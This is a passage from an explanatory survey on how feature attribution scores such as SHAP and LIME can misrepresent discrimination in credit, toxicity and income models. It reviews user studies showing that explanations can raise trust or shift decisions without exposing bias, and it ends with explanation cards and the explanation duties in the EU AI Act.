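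Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination, because removing the attribute changes the influence of a feature associated with it. They distinguish it from direct discrimination, in which the attribute itself has a legally unfair influence. They define indirect discrimination as influence through features whose relationship with the attribute is not legally acceptable. Under these definitions, a nonzero score for race shows at most that race has an influence, and calling that influence direct discrimination also requires a legal judgement.

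Their remedy is to train with the attribute and then remove its influence. For each applicant, the lender runs the full model once with each value of z and averages the outputs, weighted by how common each value is. In the example, the z terms average to zero and leave base rate − x₁, which has no gap. Group scores zero in both this model and the one that uses address, so its score cannot be used to tell them apart.

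The remedy depends on salary being a fair criterion. If discrimination has lowered group B's salaries, the averaged model passes that disadvantage on. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend correcting the salary first, which requires some knowledge of how the discrimination arose.

Grabowicz and colleagues also ran simulations in which using the attribute had opposite effects. In one, past decisions discriminated by group, and some fairness methods used the attribute to counteract this. In another, past decisions did not depend on group, but a legitimate feature was correlated with it. Methods that equalised the groups then used the attribute to cancel that correlation, which the researchers call reverse discrimination. These methods also lost accuracy.

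On three real datasets, on reoffending, credit and income, the researchers' own method gave the protected attribute no influence. Most of the methods they compared it with produced smaller demographic disparities, in some cases by using the attribute. The models with a zero score for the attribute were often not the ones with the smallest disparity. All the classifiers were logistic regressions, and the researchers had deliberately increased the racial bias in the reoffending data.

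### What scores can contribute to a fairness check

Attribution scores can show that a model uses a protected attribute directly. If a lender says its model does not use sex, a nonzero exact interventional score for sex disproves that. This is useful where the law forbids any use of the attribute, although the model's output might depend on sex only for combinations of features that no real applicant has.

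Scores can also help explain a gap that someone has already measured. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in SHAP's documentation, does this by comparing each feature's average score for women and for men. For interventional scores, this is the same calculation that Begley and colleagues use for their fairness values. The article uses simulated data on 10,000 loan applicants in which men and women have the same true risk of default, so any gap must come from an error in the data or the model.

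In one simulation, the data understate women's incomes, and the model gives women a higher average risk than men. Comparing the scores correctly traces the gap to reported income. In another simulation, two errors push women's average risk in opposite directions, and the overall gap disappears. The scores still show both errors, which an auditor who looked only at the overall gap would miss. Individual women can still be worse off, because the errors need not cancel for each of them.

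Attribution scores can trace the gap to reported income, but they cannot show whether that income was measured wrongly or women really do earn less. The SHAP article points out that reported income would account for the gap in either case. Correcting a measurement error would make the model both more accurate and more equal, whereas a real difference in income leaves the lender to decide what is fair.

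The fault may lie in the training data rather than in any feature. In a further simulation, the training data record too few of the women's defaults. This produces no gap while none of the features is related to sex. When the researchers add a score for purchases of a certain brand, which is related to sex, the model uses it to reproduce the error, and the comparison traces the gap to the brand score. Adding sex to the model as a diagnostic step moves this part of the gap from the brand score to sex. In this case, a large attribution score for sex is a sign of bad training data.

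Each feature's share of the gap is easy to interpret in these simulations because every decision tree splits on only one feature, which makes the models additive on the scale that the article explains. When features interact, a share is harder to interpret because it is an average over the orders in which features are added, as with any Shapley value. The method also explains only gaps in average output. When the protected attribute was the square of the model's one feature, the lender approved half of one group and none of the other, but both groups had the same average output, so the method had no gap to divide.

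Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods cannot certify fairness. That conclusion is too broad if fairness means only that a model does not use an attribute, since exact zeros on shuffled data can prove that. The conclusion does hold for demographic parity and equalized odds. A lender has to check demographic parity by comparing approval rates between groups, and equalized odds by making the same comparison separately for people who would repay and people who would default. Lenders usually don't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so equalized odds can be difficult to check even with full access to the model.

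## How well attributions reveal discrimination in practice

Worked examples prove that attribution scores don't always match disparities between groups, but they can't show how often the mismatch occurs in trained models or how people interpret the scores. Experiments on these questions distinguish measured disparity from perceived fairness. Measured disparity is calculated from decisions, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates. Perceived fairness is what people report when asked whether a model treats groups alike. An explanation can change perceived fairness without changing measured disparity, or the reverse.

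### Flagging biased predictions with software

Some of the most favourable results come from software that reads the scores automatically. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that decide whether an online comment is toxic. The comments mentioned a race, gender or religion but contained no slurs. For each comment, the researchers took the score with the largest absolute value among the words that named a group, and treated it as a measure of how much the model relied on those words.

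They compared this reliance with individual unfairness, their term for how much the predicted probability changes when someone swaps the group words for those of another group. If the model predicts a 0.30 probability that a comment about a black driver is toxic, and 0.22 for the same comment about a white driver, the individual unfairness is 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues tried 16 variants of attribution methods on five language models, and the best variants generally tracked individual unfairness well. One of these was occlusion, which removes a word and records how the output changes. Others used gradients to score each number in the list that a language model uses to represent a word. Averaging these scores worked much worse than taking their overall size and ignoring the signs. Positive and negative scores can cancel in an average, as they do in the misleading zeros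 described earlier.

One test used 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B, a small language model, made about comments mentioning race. The researchers flagged the half with the highest gradient scores on group words. They also asked two language models, one of them Qwen3-4B itself, whether bias had influenced each prediction.

| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness if flagged | Average unfairness if not flagged |
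|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores | 2,000 | 5.02 points | 0.09 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 399 | 4.42 points | 2.35 points |
| Qwen3-4B as judge | 86 | 0.065 points | 2.59 points |

The half of the predictions that the gradient scores flagged contained about 98% of all the individual unfairness, while the 399 that GPT-OSS-120B flagged contained about 17%. Both language models used as judges are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the table is better evidence for the gradient scores than against language models as judges.

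Part of the contrast may come from the model's confidence. When a classifier is almost certain, its gradients are close to zero and swapping a word hardly changes the probability. High gradient scores may therefore identify uncertain predictions as well as ones that depend on the group words. Flagging the least confident predictions and comparing the results would separate the two explanations.

The success of occlusion is also less surprising given that it is nearly the same measurement as individual unfairness. Occlusion removes a group word, while individual unfairness is measured by replacing it. Anyone who can run the model could swap the words directly and skip the attribution. Neither measurement covers proxies. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that toxicity classifiers are prejudiced against African-American English, and a comment in that dialect may contain no group word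 for an auditor to check.

### Choosing and retraining models

Scores that work within one model may not be comparable between models. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each smaller model, one trained normally and six trained with methods meant to reduce bias, and four ways of prompting each larger model. They ranked the versions by average reliance on group words and checked the rankings against average individual unfairness on new comments.

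No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness directly on 200 to 500 other comments. For the larger models, the direct measurement ranked all four prompts perfectly, and it often needed less computation. The researchers suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a model distributes its scores, which makes comparisons between versions unreliable.

Even a correct ranking by individual unfairness would be little help in predicting gaps between groups. In the researchers' tests, neither attributions nor the direct measurement predicted differences in accuracy or error rates better than chance. The measures can also diverge widely, as they did for BERT, an older language model, on comments about race. One version of BERT was trained on data that included comments with the group words swapped.

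| | Trained normally | Trained with swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual unfairness | 3.17 points | 0.50 points |
| Gap between groups in toxic comments missed | 10.04 points | 18.45 points |
| Gap between groups in harmless comments flagged | 0.50 points | 5.88 points |
| Accuracy | 78.38% | 76.83% |

Group words hardly affected the second version's output, yet both gaps in error rates grew. Comments about different groups differ in their other words, so a model can make more mistakes about one group without using the group's name. An auditor who looked only at the group words would have preferred the version with the larger gaps.

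Attributions were more useful as a signal during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + α × average reliance on group words,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This substantially reduced the gap in missed toxic comments for all three types of bias, usually with little loss of accuracy. Its effects on other gaps varied. The researchers chose α by measuring accuracy and fairness on separate data, so measured disparity still decided which models they kept. They think this explains why Dimanov and colleagues, who had chosen the penalty by accuracy in 2020, reached less favourable conclusions.

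Penalizing attribution scores during training could lower the scores for group words without reducing the model's reliance on them. To check, the researchers repeated their flagging test on models trained with the penalty. Occlusion and most gradient methods that ignore signs still tracked individual unfairness. Scores based on attention, the weight a language model gives each word while processing a text, became much less useful, especially if the penalty had also used attention. Integrated Gradients became less accurate after training with gradient-based penalties. An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the same kind of score that the developer used in training.

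### Comparing scores with gaps in income predictions

Scores for named columns in a table are closer to what a lender would have. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using the 1994 census data known as Adult and 2023 data for California and Louisiana. They explained up to 100 predictions for each group and outcome with LIME, SHAP and DiCE. LIME and SHAP produce attribution scores, while DiCE instead searches for small changes to a person's features that would reverse the prediction.

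The table compares the methods' results for sex with the gap in favourable predictions (predictions of a high income). The LIME and SHAP rows give the difference between men's and women's average scores for sex among people with favourable predictions. The DiCE row gives how much more often DiCE changed sex for women than for men among people with unfavourable predictions.

| | Adult | California | Louisiana |
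|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in favourable predictions | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.256 |
| LIME difference | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| SHAP difference | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| DiCE difference | 43 points | 10 points | 16 points |
| Gap after retraining without sex | 0.152 | 0.064 | 0.129 |

LIME ranks the datasets in the same order as the measured gap. SHAP ranks Adult last, even though Adult's gap is larger than California's, and DiCE ranks Adult first. Papanikou and colleagues conclude that explanations have potential for detecting bias, and all three methods did give sex a larger role against women, but their rankings differ on where the problem is worst. With only three datasets, a random ranking would be right one time in six, so LIME's success is weak evidence.

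The SHAP results rank the three datasets in the same order as the amount the gap shrank when the researchers removed sex and retrained. The gap fell by 0.013 for Adult, 0.044 for California and 0.127 for Louisiana. The orders may match because SHAP measured how much each model used sex directly, but it could also be luck. In Adult, sex had a small SHAP difference, and removing it left 92% of the gap while the scores for marital status and relationship rose. Begley and colleagues had seen the same shift towards proxies in census data.

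Removing an attribute also affected fairness measures differently. In California, the gap among people who actually earned more than $50,000 fell from 0.040 to 0.001, which almost satisfies equality of opportunity, but the overall gap of 0.064 still violated demographic parity. In Adult, removing race left the racial gap in favourable predictions almost unchanged, at 0.102 compared with 0.099.

Averaging absolute scores can also hide the direction of a feature's effect. In the Adult data, LIME gave sex almost the same average absolute score for men and women. Only the signed averages showed that sex mostly raised men's predictions and lowered women's.

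All three original models had large, statistically significant gaps between men and women. The experiment therefore tested whether scores show signs of bias when a disparity exists. It included no fair model, so it could not test whether the methods produce false positives.

### Explanations that fit some groups worse than others

An explanation can also be less accurate for one group than for another. Methods such as LIME approximate the original model with a simpler one, and fidelity is how closely the two match. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity for each group and found gaps. Robust training methods reduced the gaps in some settings but not all, so the researchers recommended telling users how large the remaining gaps are.

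An overall fidelity figure can hide such a gap. Suppose a simple model, used to explain a lender's decisions, matches them for 95% of the 900 applicants in group A and 70% of the 100 applicants in group B. Its overall fidelity is 92.5%, even though it gets the lender's decision wrong for 30% of group B. If group B is the group the lender may be treating unfairly, the explanation is least reliable for the applicants whose decisions an auditor most needs to check.

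*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compares the quality of explanations of language models for texts about different genders on three properties: faithfulness (whether the scores reflect what the model does), robustness (whether they stay similar after small changes to the input) and complexity. It reports significant gender differences in the explanations, even for models whose predictions showed no significant gender bias, so poor explanations for one group are not evidence that the model treats that group worse. However, an auditor could miss discrimination against that group that the same method would reveal for another.

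### Whether people notice bias

The software in these experiments was set in advance to check particular words or columns, but people have to work out for themselves which ones to check. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of experiments with users, lists one study in which people detected discrimination with 88.9% accuracy and described it correctly 66.7% of the time. In two other studies, people looking for biased features in a model had detection rates of about 50% or somewhat higher. The survey covers many kinds of explanation, so these figures don't show how well people do with attribution scores in particular.

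Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether it matters if a model's bias comes through a protected attribute or a proxy. They analysed answers from 350 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of the model's predictions.

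The researchers added an invented gender to each applicant in a set of real loan records. They arranged the data so that men repaid on time more often than women, and a model trained on it learned this pattern. Some participants saw profiles that included gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model was biased against women's colleges.

Each participant judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, so the ratio of women's approval rate to men's was (2/5)/(3/5), or about 0.67. US anti-discrimination guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

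Participants in the explanation groups also saw a bar chart showing each feature's contribution to the prediction. The model was linear (a logistic regression), and the bars came from its weights. For numerical features, the researchers multiplied each weight by the feature's normalised value, which is close to how SHAP scores a linear model. The bars were therefore simple and described the model accurately.

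When the profiles included gender, people who saw the bars were significantly more likely to recognise that the model was unfair. When the profiles included university, the bars made no significant difference to perceived fairness. Participants had to know or guess which universities were women's colleges before they could infer anything about gender from the bar for university. Some accepted the model's bias as a judgement of quality. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college".

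### Whether people then decide more fairly

Noticing bias did not make participants' decisions fairer. In both versions of the experiment, those who saw the bars approved significantly fewer women, and the ratio of women's to men's approval rates fell. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them.

Part of the effect may come from how the researchers counted answers, because they treated "neutral" as agreement with the model. Some people who saw the bars wrote that they were trying to "ignore gender", and those who mentioned gender when judging women tended to predict repayment or answer "neutral". If the model had predicted late repayment for a woman, a neutral answer counted as agreement that she would repay late, even when the participant distrusted the prediction.

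Participants' measured accuracy rose when they saw the bars, but this doesn't mean they became better at judging creditworthiness. The researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into the data, and their estimate of the right answers included that link, so following the model's bias could improve a participant's score.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some participants in the university groups also saw a chart showing which universities were associated with women. All participants then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the statistically significant effects. For university, disclosure means both the approval rates and the chart.

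| What the researchers added | Gender: perceived unfairness | Gender: approval ratio | University: perceived unfairness | University: approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Rose | Fell | No clear change | Fell |
| Disclosure, without explanations | No clear change | No clear change | Rose | No clear change |
| Disclosure, with explanations already present | No clear change | No clear change | Rose | Rose |
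| Explanations and disclosure together | Rose | No clear change | Rose | No clear change |

Disclosure made decisions fairer among participants who saw explanations of a model biased by university. But participants given both explanations and disclosure did not decide significantly more fairly than those given neither. Disclosure seems to have offset the harm done by the explanations.

Everyone received some disclosure before the second round, so practice could also have contributed to the changes between rounds. Participants who knew about the bias didn't always act on it. Some forgot which universities were women's colleges. One accepted the bias, reasoning that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

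In every condition, participants' decisions were still more balanced by gender than the model's own predictions. This need not mean that they were correcting the bias. Suppose someone reverses each prediction with probability q, without looking at the applicant. The expected approval rates are then

women: 0.4(1 − q) + 0.6q
men: 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q.

With q = 0.1, these are 0.42 and 0.58, and their ratio is 0.72 instead of 0.67. Random disagreement narrows the gap, so anything that makes people agree with the model more often can widen it again, whether or not they think the model is fair.

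### Accurate information that hides the discrimination

Explanations can make a model seem fairer even when they contain no attribution scores. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Because most candidates pass, it is right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for predicting that everyone will pass.

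The researchers took the term "trust junk" from earlier work on visualisations that raise trust without a meaningful connection to the model. They divided 83 people from Prolific into three groups, and each person judged eight candidates.

- The baseline group saw where the model came from, including the name of a prestigious university, along with the candidate's profile and the model's prediction.
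- The model group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- The everything group saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate's characteristics with those of other candidates, and short profiles of three similar candidates with their actual exam results.

All the information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and sex. The researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores. They also gave the similar candidates' actual results instead of the model's predictions for them, which helped hide that the model failed every Black man.

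The everything group agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. People in the everything group had followed the model in 89.3% of their mistakes, compared with 75.3% for the other groups. Their average trust rating was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group.

The evidence on perceived fairness is more mixed. On a scale from 1 to 7, the baseline group rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9, and both other groups rated it at 4.8. Answers about gender bias, bias in general and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group raised problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's rule.

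Correll and colleagues show that accurate material about a model can increase trust in it while leaving out whatever would reveal discrimination. A lender could do the same by publishing its model's accuracy and a long list of the features it collects. The study's result should not count as a failure of feature attribution, because exact interventional SHAP would have given every feature except race and sex a score of zero, and a chart of those scores would probably have alerted many participants.

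Measuring disparity would have required comparing participants' own predictions for Black men with their predictions for everyone else. Agreement with a discriminatory model doesn't measure it, because someone who accepted every prediction of success and rejected every prediction of failure would agree with the model most of the time and still approve everyone.

### What accounts for the different results

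People and software did best when the explanation named the protected attribute. Wang and colleagues gave their software a list of group words. Goyal and colleagues found that explanations with a bar for gender helped participants recognise unfairness, but a bar for university was not enough without further information. Both sets of bars came from the same kind of linear model, so attribution quality is unlikely to explain the difference.

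The type of explanation matters too. Goyal and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which showing people similar cases and their outcomes helped them notice unequal treatment. Similar cases had no such benefit in the bar exam experiment, where participants saw those candidates' actual results instead of the model's predictions for them. An auditor who uses similar cases to look for discrimination needs the model's predictions for those cases.

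Two other experiments in the same review also distinguish people's perceptions from their decisions. In one, explanations that highlighted protected attributes made the model seem less fair, and people who saw it as less fair tended to override it more, even when this made the decisions less fair. In the other, explanations led people to make less fair decisions, and they continued to do so after they stopped seeing the model's predictions. To reduce a disparity, people have to reverse particular decisions, and they can't identify those decisions from suspicion of the model alone.

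Goyal's and Correll's teams both tested members of the public who judged a few applicants one at a time. A bank examiner or professional auditor would normally have thousands of decisions, could calculate approval rates by group, and might already know the common proxies. Professionals might therefore do much better, but these experiments can't show whether attribution scores would add anything to what they could learn from approval rates.

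A test of whether people can detect bias also needs fair models, because someone who called every model biased would never miss a biased one. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues trained a fair face recognition model on balanced data and two biased models on data that showed either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front. In 32 trials, 40 participants compared saliency maps from the models.

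False alarms matter most when discrimination is uncommon. Suppose 10 of 100 models discriminate, and an auditor flags 9 of them but also flags 27 of the 90 fair ones. The auditor has found 90% of the discriminatory models, but only 9 of the 36 flagged models (25%) discriminate.

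## Why the misreadings persist, and attempts to prevent them

Critics have been publishing counterexamples to these misreadings since at least 2020. Versions of the misreadings still appear in papers from 2026, such as the asthma and COPD study and the atmospheric study described earlier. Research on users suggests several causes, some much better supported than others.

### Data scientists who trust the tool

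In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from 1994 census data. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which is made of curves that a user can plot directly. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For 10% of the high earners, they had replaced the person's age with the average, 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything suspicious.

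Only three participants noticed that two columns held the same information about education. Yet the participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. Everyone had access to a tutorial. The survey asked what each chart's axes represented, and one axis always showed the scores.

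| Chart | Described the score axis accurately | Partly accurately | Only repeated its label | Misunderstood it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for one prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| Scores plotted against a feature's value | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Global ranking | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

Some people who only repeated the label may have understood more than they wrote. But about half misunderstood the axis, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or people's actual income categories. Someone who makes that mistake has no reason to ask what the baseline is.

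About two-thirds of the respondents nevertheless considered the model ready to deploy. One concluded from the top features on a SHAP chart that bias about ethnicity or gender had little effect on the model. Another who saw the SHAP charts noted that the top feature was marital status, which partly stood in for sex in the census models described earlier.

Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names for about half of the respondents, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for deployment. Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

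In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in understanding six years later. They gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists a SHAP tutorial and a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The novices tended to treat SHAP's charts as the truth about the model, although two of them drew opposite conclusions about whether men or women were more likely to survive.

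The experts were more sceptical, partly because they could not work out how SHAP calculates its scores. One said, "right now I'm not sure if minus 0.86 is actually a slope". A SHAP score isn't a slope, and reading it as one leads to the mistaken belief that it shows what changing the feature would do. Many experts wrote their own code to check their ideas about the data instead of relying on SHAP, which is a sound response if the code tests the question directly.

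Novices averaged 81% on a ten-question test about the model and its explanations, and experts averaged 74%. The groups were small enough that chance could easily explain the difference. Both groups rated their confidence in their answers at about 6 out of 7.

### What readers add to a chart

People can also understand what a chart shows and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease, including a bar chart of each feature's overall importance.

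For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could check one against the chart, for example that glucose was the model's most important feature. The other, for example that raising a person's body mass index (BMI) and insulin would raise their predicted risk, was impossible to infer because the bars showed the size of each feature's importance but not the direction of its effect.

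With the importance chart, 68% of participants judged the first kind of statement correctly, but far fewer recognised that the second kind was impossible to infer. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the prediction, had the best result of the four explanations on the second kind, at 39%. The importance chart did significantly worse. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%.

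People who wrongly believed that the importance chart settled the second statement were also more confident than those who saw that it did not. Across all four explanations, people who were good at identifying what an explanation showed were no better than others at recognising what it left out.

Some of these errors may come from general knowledge. Many people know that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and the model may well have learned the same pattern. A participant who answered "true" could have been right about the model, even though the chart didn't justify the answer. Repeating the test with invented features would show how much people read into the chart itself. But real features such as income and age come with similar background knowledge, and readers have little reason to question their interpretation when a chart seems to confirm what they already know.

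### One word for several quantities

The wording of the theory may add to the confusion. Under the null-player property, a feature that never contributes scores zero, and readers can easily reverse this to infer that a feature scoring zero never contributes. Even *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, a paper about misleading Shapley values, states among its definitions that "a value of 0 indicates no contribution". This is true of the Shapley value, which is an average, but the separate changes it averages may not be zero.

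People often reverse conditionals in everyday reasoning too. Someone who knows that an office closes when it snows, and finds it closed, may assume it has snowed. How much the wording contributes to actual misreadings is uncertain, since neither Kaur and colleagues nor Xuan and colleagues compared different wordings of the property.

The word "importance" is just as ambiguous. Xuan and colleagues used bar charts that showed two different quantities under that name. For one model, it meant the absolute size of a feature's coefficient. For the other, a decision tree, it meant how much a feature's splits helped to separate high-risk from low-risk people in the training data.

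Shapley values alone come in many versions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight, which differ in what they substitute for an unknown feature. The table shows how much this choice can matter, using four of the versions and invented averages. The model is the earlier linear one, which adds 0.02 to the estimated risk for each recently opened account, and the applicant has opened eight.

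| What stands in for the unknown number of accounts | Average number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.16 |
| The average over all applicants | 3 | 0.10 |
| Any number from 0 to 20, equally often | 10 | −0.04 |
| The numbers for applicants the model approves | 1 | 0.14 |

All four scores are correct, but a chart labelled "SHAP value" or "importance" could show any of them. A reader who doesn't know which score is shown can't even interpret its sign.

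### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all of them knew that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

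Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into measures. The simplest, for two explanations A and B, is

feature agreement = (number of features in the top k of both A and B) / k.

If two methods share three of their top five features, their agreement is 0.6. Researchers used this measure and five others on four datasets and found that popular methods often disagreed. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

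One interviewee saw two explanations, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal. The interviewee would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second. Whether the model seems trustworthy then depends on the choice of explanation method, and judging this way favours whichever explanation matches what the user already believes. Both explanations could be right, as the table of recent accounts shows.

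*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This spares users from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement produced by training is weak evidence that any particular reading of the scores is right. Even without such training, methods can agree on a misleading answer. For the function x(1 − x) in an earlier section, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both gave x a score of zero.

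Oliveira e Silva and colleagues removed one possible source of disagreement by computing all eight versions of the Shapley value with the same kind of trained approximation. The versions still differed, though some groups of them ranked features similarly. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the definitions, so better software can't remove it.

### Errors that no test exposes

The actual outcome may eventually reveal a wrong prediction, but misreading an explanation doesn't change the model or its accuracy, so the mistake can go unnoticed. A lender who takes a zero score for sex as proof of fairness will see the same default rate and profits as before. To discover the mistake, the lender would have to run a separate check, such as comparing approval rates for men and women.

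A check can also miss a fault if it relies on the same flawed data as the model. One participant in the study by Kaur and colleagues compared average ages in the data, found the same pattern as in the SHAP chart, and concluded, "All's good!" But the planted ages had distorted both the data and the model trained on it, so the two were bound to agree.

Researchers usually evaluate attribution methods without testing whether these inferences are valid. One common test removes features in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model becomes uncertain. A feature with a score of zero is removed last, when hardly any information is left, so the test doesn't show what removing that feature alone would do. Other measures record how stable the scores are, or how few features receive most of the total.

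Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether such measures predict how useful explanations are to people. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, saw the model's score, usually with a chart of Shapley values, and decided whether the case was risky. None of the measures was positively associated with how clear participants found the explanations or how confident they felt.

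No version of the Shapley value reliably improved the participants' accuracy, but several made them more confident. With conditional Shapley values, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times as high as with no explanation. Someone who would otherwise report strong confidence half the time would report it 61% of the time. The odds of a correct decision barely changed, by an estimated factor of 0.99.

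The accuracy estimate is imprecise, however. Its standard error gives a range of about 0.68 to 1.44, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Higher confidence is consistent with this bias, but finding that people followed the model's wrong predictions more often when they saw a chart would be stronger evidence. The experiment also asked participants whether the explanations were clear but not what the scores meant, so someone could have misread a chart and still called it clear.

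### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose making whoever supplies an explanation responsible for stating which conclusions it does and does not support. They list three conclusions that a doctor might wrongly draw from a SHAP score for age. Their proposed explanation card supplements the scores with the results of extra tests on the model and instructions for interpretation.

The example card for heart disease begins with the prediction, a score of 0.565, which classifies the patient as sick. It then lists the range of each feature among the 50 most similar patients, such as ages 29 to 62. Below that, each feature has its own plot, with a red dot for the patient's score, blue dots for the similar patients' scores and a blue line fitted to the dots. Two dotted lines form an envelope that shows how far the plot could mislead.

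To compute the envelope for age, the software takes each similar patient in turn, varies only that patient's age and records the model's output. It then shifts the resulting curve up or down so that it passes through the patient's own dot. For patient i, the height of the curve at age a is

cᵢ(a) = f(a, patient i's other features) − f(patient i) + φ(patient i),

where φ is the patient's SHAP score for age. The upper dotted line is the highest of these curves at each age, and the lower one is the lowest.

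The four patients from the earlier example show how this works. For the two without angina, the predicted risk was 0.10 at age 43 and 0.50 at age 53. For the two with angina, it was 0.60 at age 43 and 0.52 at age 53.

| Patient | Age score | Curve at 43 | Curve at 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43, no angina | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.26 |
| 53, no angina | +0.14 | −0.26 | +0.14 |
| 43, angina | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
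| 53, angina | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Upper dotted line | | +0.10 | +0.26 |
| Lower dotted line | | −0.26 | −0.10 |

The average age score rises by 0.16 between the two ages, but the dotted lines are 0.36 apart. That gap allows both rising and falling curves, so a doctor should not use the plot to predict the effect of a change in age. In an additive model, all the curves would coincide and the gap would be zero.

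According to the text on the card, the scores "roughly reflect how age affects the prediction" when the lines are close together. A wide gap indicates that they don't, but Günther and colleagues do not specify how wide is too wide. The lines also cover only the 50 patients used to draw them, so the prediction for a new patient with an unusual combination of features could change by more than the lines show.

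A card like this would expose many misleading zeros, because it shows what happens when a feature changes even if its score is zero. It would be much less useful for judging fairness. In the published example, all 50 similar patients are men, so the card can't show how the prediction would change if the patient were a woman. For the earlier lender that approved people by address, a card that varied group membership would correctly show no effect, even though group A received four times as many approvals as group B.

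Günther and colleagues also designed a card for counterfactual explanations, which is easier to read. It advises a rejected loan applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks, or any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. They concede that the SHAP card is more technical and hope that others will develop simpler ones.

The researchers have not tested either card with users. The doctor's three conclusions are also their own idea of how people read SHAP. They leave it to future work to find out how people actually read explanations and whether the cards reduce errors. Such studies have become harder to run online. Naqvi and colleagues had to discard their first round of recruits because most knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the sessions.

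### Explanation duties in the EU AI Act

Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could also help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. A company that sells a diagnostic model is a provider, and a doctor who uses it could be a deployer.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and to include the information needed for this in the instructions for use. According to Günther and colleagues, under an amendment passed in 2026, this and the other requirements for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products covered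 by Annex I.

Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most kinds of Annex III system. It applies when the deployer bases the decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

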